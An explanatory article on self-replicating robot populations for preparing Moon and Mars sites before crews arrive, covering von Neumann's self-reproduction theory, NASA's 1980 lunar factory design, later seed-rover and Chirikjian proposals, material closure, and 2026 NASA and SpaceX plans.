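# Self-replicating robot populations that prepare a site before a crew arrives

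## Sending robots ahead of a crew, and why they might copy themselves

Self-replicating robots are a proposed way to prepare a site on the Moon or Mars before people arrive. A rocket would land a small set of machines, called the seed. The seed would dig up local rock and soil, extract metal and other materials, and build more machines like itself, which would do the same. Once the population was large enough, it would build the landing pads, power plant and living quarters that a crew needs.

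A self-replicating system is a machine, or a set of machines, that makes a working copy of itself from material around it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the late 1940s, so the press often calls these systems "von Neumann machines". The older and more common use of that name is for a computer that keeps its instructions and data in the same memory, a design von Neumann described in 1945. Nearly every computer since has followed that design, including ordinary laptops, which cannot copy themselves.

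Nobody has yet built a full self-replicating system, which would make a working copy of itself from raw material. So far there is theory, laboratory work on parts of the problem, and a number of designs on paper. Sending robots ahead of a crew is much more ordinary. Robots first drove on the Moon in 1970 and on Mars in 1997, and NASA now intends to have them start work on a lunar base before astronauts move in.

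### What has to work before a crew leaves

The requirements for preparing a site are stricter on Mars than on the Moon. Launch opportunities to Mars come about every 26 months and the flight takes roughly six months, so a crew that lands and finds its oxygen plant broken can neither go home at once nor expect a replacement soon. The Moon is a few days away, which leaves more room for error, but a crew there needs much the same things.

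Site preparation begins with a landing pad. Scientific American's *Inside NASA’s ‘very ambitious’ moon base plan* describes NASA's picture of a mature base, which has a prepared pad and a berm, a bank of piled rock, between the pad and everything else. The commercial lander IM-1 snapped a leg when it touched down on unprepared lunar ground in 2024. Building a pad is hard because lunar gravity is a sixth of Earth's, so a digging machine weighs too little to grip the soil. Kenneth Stafford, a robotics engineer at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, told the magazine that nobody can simply ship a heavy bulldozer and start it. He expects packing down a pad to be easier than piling up berms, because the soil compresses readily, at least in simulations.

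Power comes next. Most of the Moon gets about fourteen days of sunlight followed by fourteen of darkness, and equipment that cannot store or generate energy through the night freezes. In *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026), Jim Cantrell, a former SpaceX vice president, says the long night makes nuclear power unavoidable. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, says in the same article that the work would follow a similar order to developing empty land, with a road, energy and communications in place before any factory.

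Radiation shielding at the site matters more for a long stay, but it can't reduce the dose a crew receives in flight. Ellery and Muscatello (2020), in *Provisioning the Naked Astronaut with Bounty on Mars using Robotic Self-Replicators*, put the dose from a whole Mars mission at about 1 sievert, with only 0.12 of that coming from 500 days on the surface. The detector on NASA's Curiosity rover has measured a higher surface rate, about 0.64 millisieverts a day, or 0.32 sieverts over the same stay. On either figure, most of the dose comes in flight. Ellery and Muscatello also doubt that loose soil would stop cosmic rays well, and they prefer concrete made from Martian gypsum because of the water it holds.

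The crew also needs air and water, propellant for the trip home, and a habitat that holds pressure. In 2021 NASA estimated that lifting four astronauts off Mars would take about 7 tonnes of fuel and 25 tonnes of oxygen, whereas the same crew would breathe only about one tonne of oxygen in a year. Delivering a habitat doesn't show that it will hold pressure. In April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told Congress that the shells of two habitable modules for the cancelled Gateway space station had corroded while still on Earth.

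A site is ready when all its systems have run unattended for a stated period and the return propellant is already in the tanks. "Unattended" means that nobody at the site repairs or adjusts anything, though controllers on Earth may still send commands. The mission's planners choose the length of the period. On Mars, a reasonable minimum would be the 26 months between launch opportunities, which covers a full Martian year with its dust season and matches the time a crew might have to wait for help. On the Moon, several cycles of day and night might be enough. Landing the equipment, or testing every machine once, does not make a site ready.

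### Shallow and deep use of local resources

Rockets can carry less if some supplies and equipment are made from materials at the site. Space engineers call this in-situ resource utilisation, and nearly all plans for Mars include some of it. Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, and Muscatello, of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, divide it into shallow and deep use. Shallow use means making consumables such as oxygen, water and propellant by fairly simple chemistry. Deep use means making the equipment, including drills and rovers.

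The standard recipe for propellant shows how far shallow use can go. A machine filters carbon dioxide from the thin Martian air, compresses it, and passes it with hydrogen over a nickel or ruthenium catalyst at 250 to 300 °C. This is the Sabatier reaction, and it gives methane, which is the fuel, and water:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

An electric current then splits the water into oxygen, which the engine also burns, and hydrogen, which goes back to the start. The loop returns only half the hydrogen it uses. Early schemes would have shipped the rest from Earth, which Ellery and Muscatello consider impractical; they would get it by splitting Martian water instead. Taken together the steps then come to

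CO₂ + 2H₂O → CH₄ + 2O₂

with four kilograms of oxygen for each kilogram of methane, about the proportion a rocket engine wants.

By those proportions, NASA's 7 tonnes of fuel would require about 16 tonnes of Martian water, assuming the fuel is methane. Ellery and Muscatello regard water-bearing minerals as the most promising source at low latitudes. These minerals contain 2 to 13 per cent water, so a robot would have to dig and heat between 120 and 790 tonnes of material, depending on the site. By their figures, splitting water takes 5.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Splitting about 32 tonnes, which includes water recycled in the process, would take a steady 9 kilowatts over 26 months, not counting the power needed to dig, heat the soil or chill the gases to liquids. A modest fleet of ordinary machines could plausibly do this work.

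Only a small part of this has been done on Mars. Perseverance carried an experiment named MOXIE, which took in Martian air, heated it to about 800 °C and used an electric current to pull oxygen out of the carbon dioxide through a ceramic membrane. MOXIE ran sixteen times between April 2021 and August 2023. NASA reported that it made 122 grams of oxygen in total, with a best rate of 12 grams an hour, twice the target, at a purity of 98 per cent or better. At that rate, making the 25 tonnes needed for an ascent would take almost 240 years. To finish within 26 months, a plant would have to make about 1.3 kilograms an hour, 110 times MOXIE's best, and run day and night, whereas MOXIE ran for short spells. MOXIE showed that the chemistry works in real Martian air, dust included, but it is still unknown whether a plant can run for as long and at as large a scale as preparing a site requires.

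Deep use has not been demonstrated in this way, since no machine has smelted metal or made a part on Mars. Martian soil is rich in iron oxides, which Ellery and Muscatello propose to reduce with carbon monoxide made from the air, much as furnaces on Earth do. They would take nickel and cobalt from iron meteorites on the surface. They argue that nine elements (iron, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, selenium, silicon, carbon, hydrogen and chlorine) are enough for any moving mechanism, provided the designer accepts substitutes such as iron-alloy wire in place of copper. The hard part is turning those elements into motors and electronics, which determines how much of itself a system can make.

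### The ten-tonne seed and the plain alternative

Ellery and Muscatello base their mission on deep use. A single mobile seed rover of about 10 tonnes, fitted with machine tools, lands on Mars before the astronauts launch. It gathers and processes soil, rock and gas, makes copies of its own components and assembles them into a second rover of the same kind. Each copy can do the same, so the population grows until it reaches the productive capacity the planners want. Along the way it also produces haulage rovers, drills, rock crushers, chemical plants and 3D printers that will later serve the crew. The rovers then switch from copying themselves to building other products, which might include the whole habitat and the vehicle that lifts the crew off the surface. If all goes well, they finish before anyone leaves Earth.

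Robots that copy themselves on Mars could reduce the mass that has to be launched from Earth. Ellery and Muscatello estimate that an ambitious mission for six people needs about 100 tonnes of payload if its life support, instruments, habitat and power systems all come from Earth. If machines on Mars could make the surface equipment, that payload would fall to 20 tonnes of life support, most of it water. A 10-tonne seed that doubled three times would become 80 tonnes of machinery, but only the original 10 tonnes would have to be launched. Copying might also make the mission more flexible. Ellery and Muscatello expect the grown population to make products on demand, and they note that Earth could send designs to 3D printers on Mars, so the site could in principle produce a tool that nobody had packed.

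Most of this exists only as designs on paper. Ellery and Muscatello report laboratory progress in 3D-printing electric motors, but they present their larger claim, that a system able to print motors and electronics could print almost anything, as a hypothesis. Landing the seed is also a problem, because it would weigh ten times as much as Perseverance, which at just over a tonne is among the heaviest things anyone has landed on Mars.

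The simpler alternative is to ship robots that dig, haul and build but do not reproduce. Capacity then grows in proportion to the number of landings, which is expensive, but planners know what they have at each landing. Engineers can test every machine on Earth and replace a rover design that fails with a better one on the next flight. Using many landers also spreads the risk. Only half of the uncrewed lunar landings attempted this century have succeeded, according to Scientific American, and a programme of seventy landers can absorb losses that would end a programme of one. Planners could also spread the risk by sending several self-replicating seeds, but that would give up some of the saving.

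Robots shipped from Earth can also handle shallow resource use, such as making oxygen, because an oxygen plant doesn't have to be built on Mars to work there. I think the comparison that matters is between these shipped robots and self-replicating ones, and discussions of self-replication tend to omit it.

If a fleet of robots already makes its own propellant, air and water, letting the robots copy themselves saves only the mass of the equipment. They have to make that saving before the crew's launch date, and whether they can depends on how fast the population doubles.

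### Plans and hardware in late 2026

NASA plans to supply its Moon base from Earth rather than send machines that copy themselves. The programme it announced in March 2026 would cost $30 billion over eleven years. Scientific American's list of its contents includes 79 launches, 73 landers, 10 crew buggies, 12 hopping drones, four habitat modules and a 20-kilowatt nuclear reactor, but nothing that makes other machines. The rovers are meant to be simple and to wear out after a short working life. That suits a programme with regular deliveries, but a self-replicating machine would have to last long enough to copy itself.

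The programme has three phases. In March, *NASA Plans $30 Billion Moon Base* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reported that the first would run through 2028 and use rovers to choose a site, the second would add partly habitable structures through 2031, and the third would begin heavy construction in 2032. In its August progress report, NASA (2026) counted more than twenty robotic landings in the first phase, which by then ran through 2029, and expected robots to "begin assembling the infrastructure needed for human habitation" before astronauts arrive. All of these robots would be made on Earth.

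The August report also gives a fair picture of what hardware existed. Blue Origin had assembled the structure, engines and avionics of its first Blue Moon cargo lander and had tested it in a vacuum chamber. Voyager's Griffin-1 lander, due to carry an Astrolab rover, was still in environmental testing. Northrop Grumman was developing equipment to survive the lunar night, which any unattended site will need to do. The crew landers were further behind. In late May, Scientific American noted that neither SpaceX nor Blue Origin had yet soft-landed anything on the Moon, and in October *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026) described landers still in development. Funding has advanced faster than the hardware. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) reported up to $10 billion in new launch and cargo contracts in November, towards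 a base for astronauts by 2032.

NASA's humanoid robots belong to a separate and smaller effort. Engineers at Johnson Space Center finished an early version of Valkyrie, a two-legged robot, in 2013, and its relative Robonaut 2 has flown on the International Space Station. Tech Briefs' *Meet NASA's Humanoid Robot R5* mentions that Valkyrie might perform tasks before people arrive. However, the team's leader, Shaun Azimi, emphasizes making human exploration safer and more sustainable, and says the team is not trying to replace explorers (Grimm, 2026, *Reliable Robots*, quoted in Paul, 2026, *NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon*). A photograph in Grimm's profile shows Valkyrie lifting a duffel bag while a man in a virtual-reality headset apparently steers it. Building a landing pad without human control would be much harder than this, and building another Valkyrie would be harder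 still.

SpaceX's plans come closer to deep resource use. In August 2026, on the company's first earnings call after going public, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that SpaceX would build factories on the Moon with the help of robots, then move on to Mars. Gerut found the same goal in the company's regulatory filings. The factories would mine aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and make satellites for AI computing, which an electromagnetic launcher would throw into space. Chips and some other materials would still come from Earth. Matthews expects such factories to arrive in pieces and be assembled on the surface without human hands.

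The factory in that plan would rely heavily on local resources by making satellites out of lunar metal, but it would not reproduce itself. The plan as filed would therefore not produce a self-replicating system even if every part of it succeeded. It also depends on SpaceX's new Starship rocket, which is still in development and made a suborbital test flight in May. Musk said SpaceX delivers about 2,500 tons to orbit a year and aims to deliver 1 million tons a year with Starship, a 400-fold increase. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that Musk's dates are usually a few years too early.

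Musk's remarks about self-copying machines go well beyond the filings and concern Optimus, the humanoid robot that his car company, Tesla, is developing. Finviz reported that on 3 February 2026, answering a question about self-replicating space probes, he predicted that Optimus would become the first von Neumann machine and could set up a civilization unaided on "any viable planet". Asked a similar question in June, he instead said the first such probe would be a "legion" of the robots combined with solar panels, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). According to an undated report on Webull, he specified about 1 million Optimus units and 1 gigawatt of solar power, able to replicate entirely from local materials.

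The version with numbers is more interesting because it no longer treats a single robot as the thing that copies itself. A humanoid robot has hands but no furnace, chemical plant or chip factory, so only the whole collection could reproduce, and it would have to include equipment that Musk's list leaves out. It would also be much heavier than Ellery and Muscatello's seed. At the 57 kilograms that Tesla gave for the robot in 2021, a million robots weigh 57,000 tonnes, or 380 Starship loads at the 150 tonnes each that SpaceX has aimed to carry to Mars. Most of the robots would presumably have to be made on site, which assumes that the collection can already reproduce.

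Tesla has had trouble making Optimus on Earth. Musk predicted thousands of units for 2025, but by April he said Chinese export controls on the rare-earth materials in the robot's motors were holding up production (Fortune, 2025). A January 2026 article still discussed the effects of a slow rollout (Fortune, 2026). Robots meant to build their successors out of Martian soil would need a motor that doesn't depend on imported rare earths.

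## How a machine, or a population of machines, can copy itself

One of the usual reasons for thinking that machines cannot reproduce, according to Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), is that a machine would need an endless plan to copy itself. A machine needs a plan to build something complicated, so to copy itself it would need a plan of the whole machine. But the machine carries the plan, so a complete plan would have to include a plan of the plan, then a plan of that, and so on. The book came out of a 1980 NASA summer study, which went on to design a self-replicating factory for the Moon.

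Doing without a plan doesn't seem to help, because a machine that copied itself by inspecting its own parts would miss the part that does the inspecting.

In one of John von Neumann's models, a machine fills a rectangle of cells α wide and β high. He calculated that a list of every cell's state, with a separator between entries, takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells. That is more than twice the machine's area, so the list cannot fit inside the machine it describes.

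Von Neumann concluded that a machine above a certain level of complexity can build others as complicated as itself, or more so, while below that level each generation must be simpler than the last. He reasoned from the observations that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and that living things reproduce without each generation becoming simpler. He never worked out where the level lies, though he guessed that a machine made of very simple parts would need millions of them to reach it.

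### Building from a description, then copying it

Von Neumann's answer, which he gave in lectures in 1948 and 1949, was to keep the description separate from the machine and use it twice. Let X be any machine that consists of certain standard parts, and write φ(X) for its description, a string of symbols that sets out the steps for building it. Three devices then do the work:

- The constructor, A, takes φ(X) and builds X. Because it can do this for any X in the class, it is a universal constructor.
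- The copier, B, duplicates φ(X) symbol by symbol, without acting on what the symbols mean.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off.

Suppose that A, B and C are joined together and hold φ(X). C starts B, which copies the description. C then starts A, which builds X from one of the copies. Finally, C attaches a remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose, so the product is X + φ(X). Now let X be the three devices themselves:

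(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

There is no endless series of plans, because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three devices and doesn't have to describe itself. The copier gives the offspring its description, so the constructor doesn't have to build one. The argument isn't circular either, because A, B and C have to work for any X. An engineer could therefore design all three before anyone decided to feed them their own description.

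The number of copies affects whether the parent can reproduce again. In von Neumann's lecture version, the copier uses up the original description to make two copies. The constructor uses up one copy as it builds, and the other goes to the offspring. The parent is still intact but has no description left, so it cannot reproduce again, and the number of machines able to reproduce stays at one. If the copier makes three copies instead, the parent keeps one, and each round turns one complete system into two. A copier that leaves the original untouched, as copying a computer file does, has the same effect.

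Living cells also use their description twice, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it for the daughter cell. Von Neumann proposed his scheme several years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

A system that only copied itself would be useless to a crew. Von Neumann's design also allows for a further device, D, which can be anything the constructor can build. Given φ(A + B + C + D), the system reproduces and also makes a D, which at a lunar site might be a drill or a paving robot. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) call such machines manufacturing self-replicators, to distinguish them from machines that merely copy themselves. In a passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle describes self-copying as only a means of making other things cheaply.

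### A sea of parts and a grid of cells

Von Neumann first pictured a physical machine floating in what Freitas and Gilbreath call a "sea" of spare parts. Later writers call this the kinematic model. The machine follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part with an arm and tests it, and if the part is wrong, it throws it back and tries another. Once it has the right part, it looks for the next, joins the two, and continues until it has built a second body. It then copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches that machine on. Copying the tape after building the body, rather than before, makes no difference to the logic.

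Von Neumann sketched a self-replicating machine built from eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a contracting muscle, a welding device and a cutting device. The machine could recognise a muscle, for instance, by stimulating it to see whether it contracted. Von Neumann left out force and energy, and he assumed a supply of ready-made parts. A robot population on the Moon would have to make every girder and muscle from soil before it could assemble anything.

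The kinematic model was also too loosely defined for a proof. Von Neumann turned to an endless grid of square cells, as the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had suggested. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of cells in an otherwise blank region. It builds by extending an arm of active cells into blank space and sending signals along it, which set the cells at the far end to the states given in the description. When the new pattern is complete, a last signal starts it and the arm withdraws.

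Von Neumann died in 1957 with the design unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966. Together they proved that the rules of the grid allow a universal constructor, which can build any pattern of inactive cells from a description of that pattern. The constructor can itself begin as an inactive pattern, so it can build a copy of itself and start it. Self-copying is therefore logically possible, even for a machine that also does other work. In *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their book, Taylor and Dorin put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells. They date the first working computer version, which simplified the design somewhat, to 1995.

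The proof gives little guidance on engineering. As Freitas and Gilbreath point out, nothing on the grid really moves. A machine "moves" when signals erase it in one place and redraw it in another. All the cells change at the same instant, however far apart, and a machine has no general way to determine an unfamiliar cell's state, which severely limits repair. *From Idea to Reality* adds that the design ignores fuel and has no means of maintaining itself, so almost any outside damage would disable it. Von Neumann admitted that by assuming ready-made parts he had set aside half the problem, and perhaps the more important half.

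### What the offspring inherits

Keeping the description separate also determines which faults pass from one generation to the next. If a robot with a bent arm builds another robot, it makes the new arm from the description, which still specifies a straight one. If the damage is serious enough, the parent will fail to finish the copy, but in most cases the copy will not inherit the fault.

A change in the description passes to the offspring, which is built from the altered version and carries a copy of it. If the change is in the part that describes A, B or C, the offspring will usually be unable to reproduce. If it is in the part that describes D, the offspring reproduces normally, but it and all its descendants make a slightly different D. Von Neumann compared this to mutation in living things, where most random changes are harmful but some survive and spread.

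A fault in the parent's body can become hereditary despite the barrier between body and description, because a damaged copier can write mistakes into the description as it copies. Engineers would have to check each copied description against the original.

Copying from inspection would remove the barrier altogether, because the machine would copy its parts as they are, including a bent arm. Von Neumann doubted that this could work, because probing a working machine would disturb it, and he suspected that the attempt would lead to logical paradoxes. In the 1970s Richard Laing showed that it was possible in principle. In the version Freitas and Gilbreath describe, the machine first builds a small analyser, which moves over the machine, identifies each part and reports back. The machine then builds a duplicate from the report.

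The NASA team preferred a stored description for real systems, mainly because it is simpler, but they saw a use for self-inspection in repair. A machine that compares its present structure with its stored description can find which part has changed and may then be able to replace it.

### What counts as a copy

Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on the lunar factory, draw four properties from von Neumann's work:

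1. Logical universality: the machine can do any computation that a general-purpose computer can, which it needs in order to follow complex instructions.
2. Construction capability: it can handle information, energy and materials of the kind that make up its own body.
3. Constructional universality: it can build any machine of finite size from a given set of part types, as long as the parts don't run out.
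4. Self-reproduction: it is itself one of the machines that can be built from those parts.

A versatile constructor does not necessarily have the last property. A workshop two metres across that could build every possible machine under a metre across would be very versatile, but it could not build another workshop like itself. Conversely, a machine that only made copies of itself would not need to be universal. The constructor is universal for the sake of D. Planners who want landing pads, oxygen tanks and haulage robots from the same system need a constructor that can follow many different descriptions.

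These properties help with cases that the short definition of a self-replicating system leaves unclear. Von Neumann raised the case of a growing crystal, which reproduces in the naive sense that it takes in material from a solution and repeats its own pattern. He excluded it by requiring that a self-reproducing system be able to pass on changes as well as its original form. A crystal also has no description that could be replaced with another, and it can't build anything except more crystal.

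A 3D printer that prints some of its own parts comes closer. It works from a description, which is easy to copy, and it can make many other objects. But a typical machine prints its brackets and gears in plastic, while a person buys the motors and circuit boards and assembles the new printer, so the printer does only part of the constructor's job.

Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme example of replication that relies on its surroundings. A working industrial robot stands beside a row of others that are complete except for one fuse each. It takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, making a second working robot. This meets the wording of the definition, but nearly all the work went into building the neighbour beforehand. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difficulty of replication by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. The fuse robot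 needs a very short program, whereas a machine that could build itself out of random atoms would need an enormously long one. People fall in between, since a human body relies on an environment that already contains food and other living things.

A factory that makes robots from bought components is a more realistic test. Freitas and Zachary report that in September 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. Such a plant multiplies robots, but it doesn't produce another plant, and it depends on other firms for bearings, chips and machine tools. A larger system that includes those suppliers, their mines and their workers does reproduce itself, because industrial economies make all the machines they use. A claim that a system replicates is therefore incomplete without a list of what its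 surroundings provide. Closure measures the share of its needs that the system provides for itself.

The NASA team proposed four stages of demonstration, each with less help than the one before. In the first, a robot would assemble a duplicate from finished parts and subassemblies, and the duplicate would then have to make another, which the team called the fertility test. The fuse robot falls short of this stage. In the second, the system would also assemble other useful products. In the third, the team would supply only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth, only ore and soil. A self-replicating seed on the Moon would have to pass the fourth stage.

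### Single machines and whole factories

In unit replication, every machine in the population can make a complete copy of itself from surrounding material, without help from any other kind of machine. In factory replication, specialised machines work together to make and assemble new machines of every kind in the population, in the numbers the whole population needs, but none can copy itself alone.

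In these terms, Ellery and Muscatello's rover was meant for unit replication, while Elon Musk's "legion" of humanoid robots could reproduce only by factory replication.

Von Neumann's scheme shows why a population can reproduce even though its members cannot do so individually. The constructor cannot copy its description, the copier cannot build, and the controller can do neither. He remarked that the necessary parts of a self-reproducing system may be ones "which are not themselves self-reproductive". Freitas and Merkle credit this remark as the clue that led the 1980 team to its two approaches. The team called factory replication "unit growth" because its example was a single factory that grew larger.

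Whether a design counts as unit replication or factory replication depends on what one counts as a machine. The 1980 study's design for unit replication, by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, is a field of factories. Each has its own mines, parts plant, power supply and universal constructor, and can build another complete factory on a neighbouring plot. In one layout, every factory builds three more and then switches to making products. This is unit replication if each factory counts as one machine, but factory replication if the cranes and trucks inside it are counted separately, because none of them can copy itself.

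In unit replication, one surviving machine can rebuild the population if its description is intact. In factory replication, the surviving machines must together be able to make every missing kind of machine, so the loss of one specialised machine can stop all copying even when hundreds of others still work.

### NASA's growing factory of 1980

The team's other design, which built on earlier work by Robert Freitas, is the most detailed early design for factory replication. A 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon and unfolds into a round factory 120 metres across. The factory uses 1.7 megawatts and can make 100 tonnes of machinery like its own in a year. It then grows outwards from its rim.

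Freitas and Merkle describe eight subsystems, three of which operate outside the factory. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the site and haul it to the factory. They also level ground, dig cellars, tow other machines and tip waste back along the inner edge of the pit. Five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt levelled soil into flat slabs of basalt, on which the rest of the factory stands. As waste fills the pit from the inside, the paving robots can cover it, and the factory advances over ground it has already mined. A network of radio beacons lets robots work out their position when they are away from the factory.

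Soil then enters a chemical sector, which separates the minerals and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. A fabrication sector casts parts, finishes the most precise ones with lasers and makes electronics. In an assembly sector, warehouse robots store and fetch the finished parts, and automatic equipment fits them together and inspects the result. Mobile assembly and repair robots carry the subassemblies to the edge of the factory, where they install them in new machines or use them to repair old ones. The platform has two identical halves, each with all three sectors.

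The last two subsystems serve the whole site. A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, schedules production and directs smaller computers in each sector. The design also allows control from Earth. A canopy of solar cells above the site supplies all the electricity. The 1.7 megawatts averages 150 watts per square metre over the disc, about a ninth of the sunlight that reaches it when the Sun is overhead. The canopy produces nothing during the lunar night, so the factory would have to store energy or stop. For the companion design, Freitas and Gilbreath list generators that burn aluminium or magnesium with oxygen, using metal and oxygen made with spare power during the day.

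The plan fits von Neumann's scheme fairly well. Fabrication and assembly act as the constructor, the computer acts as controller and copier, and the warehouse replaces the sea of parts. Freitas and Zachary estimate that the description would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory card today. Von Neumann's scheme has no counterpart to the systems that stock the warehouse, which make up much of the factory.

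The order of deployment shows how much ordinary site preparation the seed needs before it can copy anything. Freitas and Zachary give nine steps:

1. A spacecraft in orbit maps the landing area in detail, down to one metre.
2. The seed lands as near the centre of that area as it can.
3. Assembly and repair robots come out, with mining robots to help, and put up a small temporary solar array.
4. The robots and the computer choose the exact site.
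5. The robots set up and calibrate three beacons, the fewest that can fix a position.
6. Mining robots level the ground.
7. The five paving robots start laying the platform.
8. Once there is enough platform, the robots move the main computer to its centre.
9. They raise the solar canopy and then install the sectors, beginning with the chemical one.

Paving and unpacking overlap and together take a year. A disc 120 metres across covers about 11,300 square metres, so the five paving robots would have to average 31 square metres a day between them. Since they melt the soil with sunlight, they would have to pave about twice that during the lunar day and nothing at night. During this first year, the seed prepares its own site. Robots that could do this could also level and pave a landing pad for people without ever copying themselves.

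The team chose round numbers for the headline figures rather than deriving them from a working model. One hundred tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered to the Moon. It also fell within the range of earlier proposals, and NASA's former administrator Robert Frosch had already used it in public. The one engineering reason not to go much smaller was that the acid plant does not scale down well below about a tonne, and the design has two at 1.25 tonnes each. The team assumed the one-year replication time on similar grounds. Freitas and Zachary call the component numbers "only crude estimates" and give a power range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, the top of which is almost seven times the nominal figure.

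This factory would be a self-replicating system in the full sense because it could build a complete new seed, including the computer, and send it to another site. Growth alone would not be enough, because a disc of twice the area with one central computer is still a single factory and could not be cut into two working ones.

### Which machines the factory can afford to lose

Factory robots make parts and assemble other machines. Worker robots dig, haul, pave, build and repair, but cannot make other machines. Most of the lunar robots clearly belong to one group. The mobile assembly and repair robots do both kinds of work, but they count as factory robots because they assemble new machines. Warehouse robots operate inside the factory but only store and carry, so they are workers.

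The table lists what would happen if every robot of one kind failed. These consequences are inferred from how material moves through the design, and no one has tested them.

| Robots | Kind | What the population loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Worker | Fresh soil, levelling and towing. Production continues until stored material runs out. |
| Paving | Worker | Room to expand. The existing factory keeps running. |
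| Warehouse | Worker | The supply of parts to assembly, even when the shelves are full. |
| Casting and fixed assembly | Factory | New parts, spares and machines. Workers carry on until they wear out. |
| Mobile assembly and repair | Factory | Installation and repairs. Finished subassemblies pile up while breakdowns accumulate. |

Losing part of the factory is more serious than losing worker robots, because only the factory can make replacements. If all the mining robots broke down, the fabrication and assembly sectors could build another, provided that the warehouse held enough parts. If the casting equipment broke down, the mining robots could not make moulds, however many were still working. The two halves of the platform offer some protection, because one could in principle make replacement equipment for the other. The mobile assembly and repair robots have no obvious substitute. They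 install replacements for other machines, so if the last of them failed, nothing could install its replacement. A sensible seed design would include several of these robots and spare parts for them.

The central computer and the canopy are also weak points, because the whole site stops if either fails. Control from Earth would reduce the dependence on the computer, which is a practical reason, besides safety, to keep people involved.

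If a population lost its workers, such as its paving robots, the factory could keep making machine parts for some time, but the population could not finish the landing pad the crew needs. Permanently losing the factory robots might be acceptable if they had already built enough workers. The population could no longer grow or replace its losses, but the workers might still complete the site.

### Chirikjian's general-purpose robots

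Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University proposed a simpler design in 2002. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, his factory has four subsystems: multifunctional robots, a plant for refining and casting, solar power, and electromagnetic rail guns. Each robot has a mobile base, arms and interchangeable tools. The robots mine, carry material around a site about a kilometre wide, and assemble all four subsystems, including more robots.

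This removes most of the division between factory robots and worker robots. In the 1980 design, a paving robot cannot replace an assembly robot, but in Chirikjian's, any working robot can take over another's task by changing tools. These robots are probably less efficient, since a general-purpose robot is unlikely to dig as well as a front loader. They still don't achieve unit replication. Each can assemble a copy of itself only from a full set of parts, and the parts come from the casting plant, so only the factory as a whole reproduces itself.

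Chirikjian also chose to make parts by casting, which is easier to reproduce because a casting can be used to make a mould for more castings. The 1980 factory finishes its most precise parts with lasers, so it must also be able to make lasers. To spread the system, the robots pack a new factory into an iron casing and a rail gun fires it across the Moon to another site. Only one section of the gun has to come from Earth, because the robots can make a mould from it and cast the others. It is less clear how a furnace and its robots would survive the landing.

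Chirikjian's follow-up study for NASA in 2003 and 2004 cut the first delivery to between five and ten tonnes, a tenth or less of the mass of the 1980 seed. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would consist of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. The 100-tonne seed was supposed to be able to reproduce as soon as it was unpacked, whereas people on Earth would control Chirikjian's robots remotely while the robots built the full factory. Losing one of the two robots would halve the workforce, although the other could assemble a replacement if it had the parts.

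The later study also included experiments. Chirikjian's group built robots that assembled working copies of themselves from ready-made subsystems, which is close to the first of the NASA team's four stages. They built simple computers from individual logic gates, and they used substitute materials to test whether a robot could assemble an actuator, the part that produces movement, from cast shapes and molten metal. They also partly demonstrated a way to sort lunar soil without water. For the robots' control circuits they proposed relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but much easier to make from lunar material than chips. The group judged the whole system feasible within ten to forty years, if existing technologies could be combined in new ways. None of the experiments combined these steps, and the robots that copied themselves started with finished subsystems that had not been made from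 soil.

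## How much of itself the system must be able to make

Chirikjian's robots had little closure, the share of its own needs that a system supplies for itself. There are four kinds of closure:

- Material closure: the system gets every element and compound it uses from local soil, rock, ice or air.
- Parts closure: it can turn those materials into every component of its own machines, including the tools that make the components.
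- Energy closure: it collects enough power to run itself and to build its copy, along with the copy's power plant.
- Information closure: it holds its own description and makes its own decisions, without instructions from Earth.

A system can have high closure of one kind and low closure of another. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes its own plastic parts, but its energy and material closure are zero because it uses mains electricity and bought plastic.

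A system that can make every item must also make enough of each in time. Suppose each copy of a factory contains 400 motors and the factory can make 100 a year. It has full parts closure for motors, but a copy will take at least four years, however fast it makes everything else. If it must also replace 100 of its own motors each year, it will never finish a copy.

### What a small shortfall costs

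Engineers usually give closure as a percentage of mass. If a 100-tonne seed on the Moon doubles ten times, it grows to 102,400 tonnes, which adds 102,300 tonnes of machinery. Earth has to send whatever part of that the system cannot make.

| Closure by mass | Imports during growth (tonnes) | Total launched, with the seed (tonnes) | Tonnes on site per tonne launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 | 10,330 | 10 |
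| 96% | 4,092 | 4,192 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 102 | 202 | 506 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 1,024 |

At 90 per cent closure, the imports weigh a hundred times as much as the seed. About half of them are needed during the last doubling, because each doubling adds slightly more mass than all the earlier ones combined.

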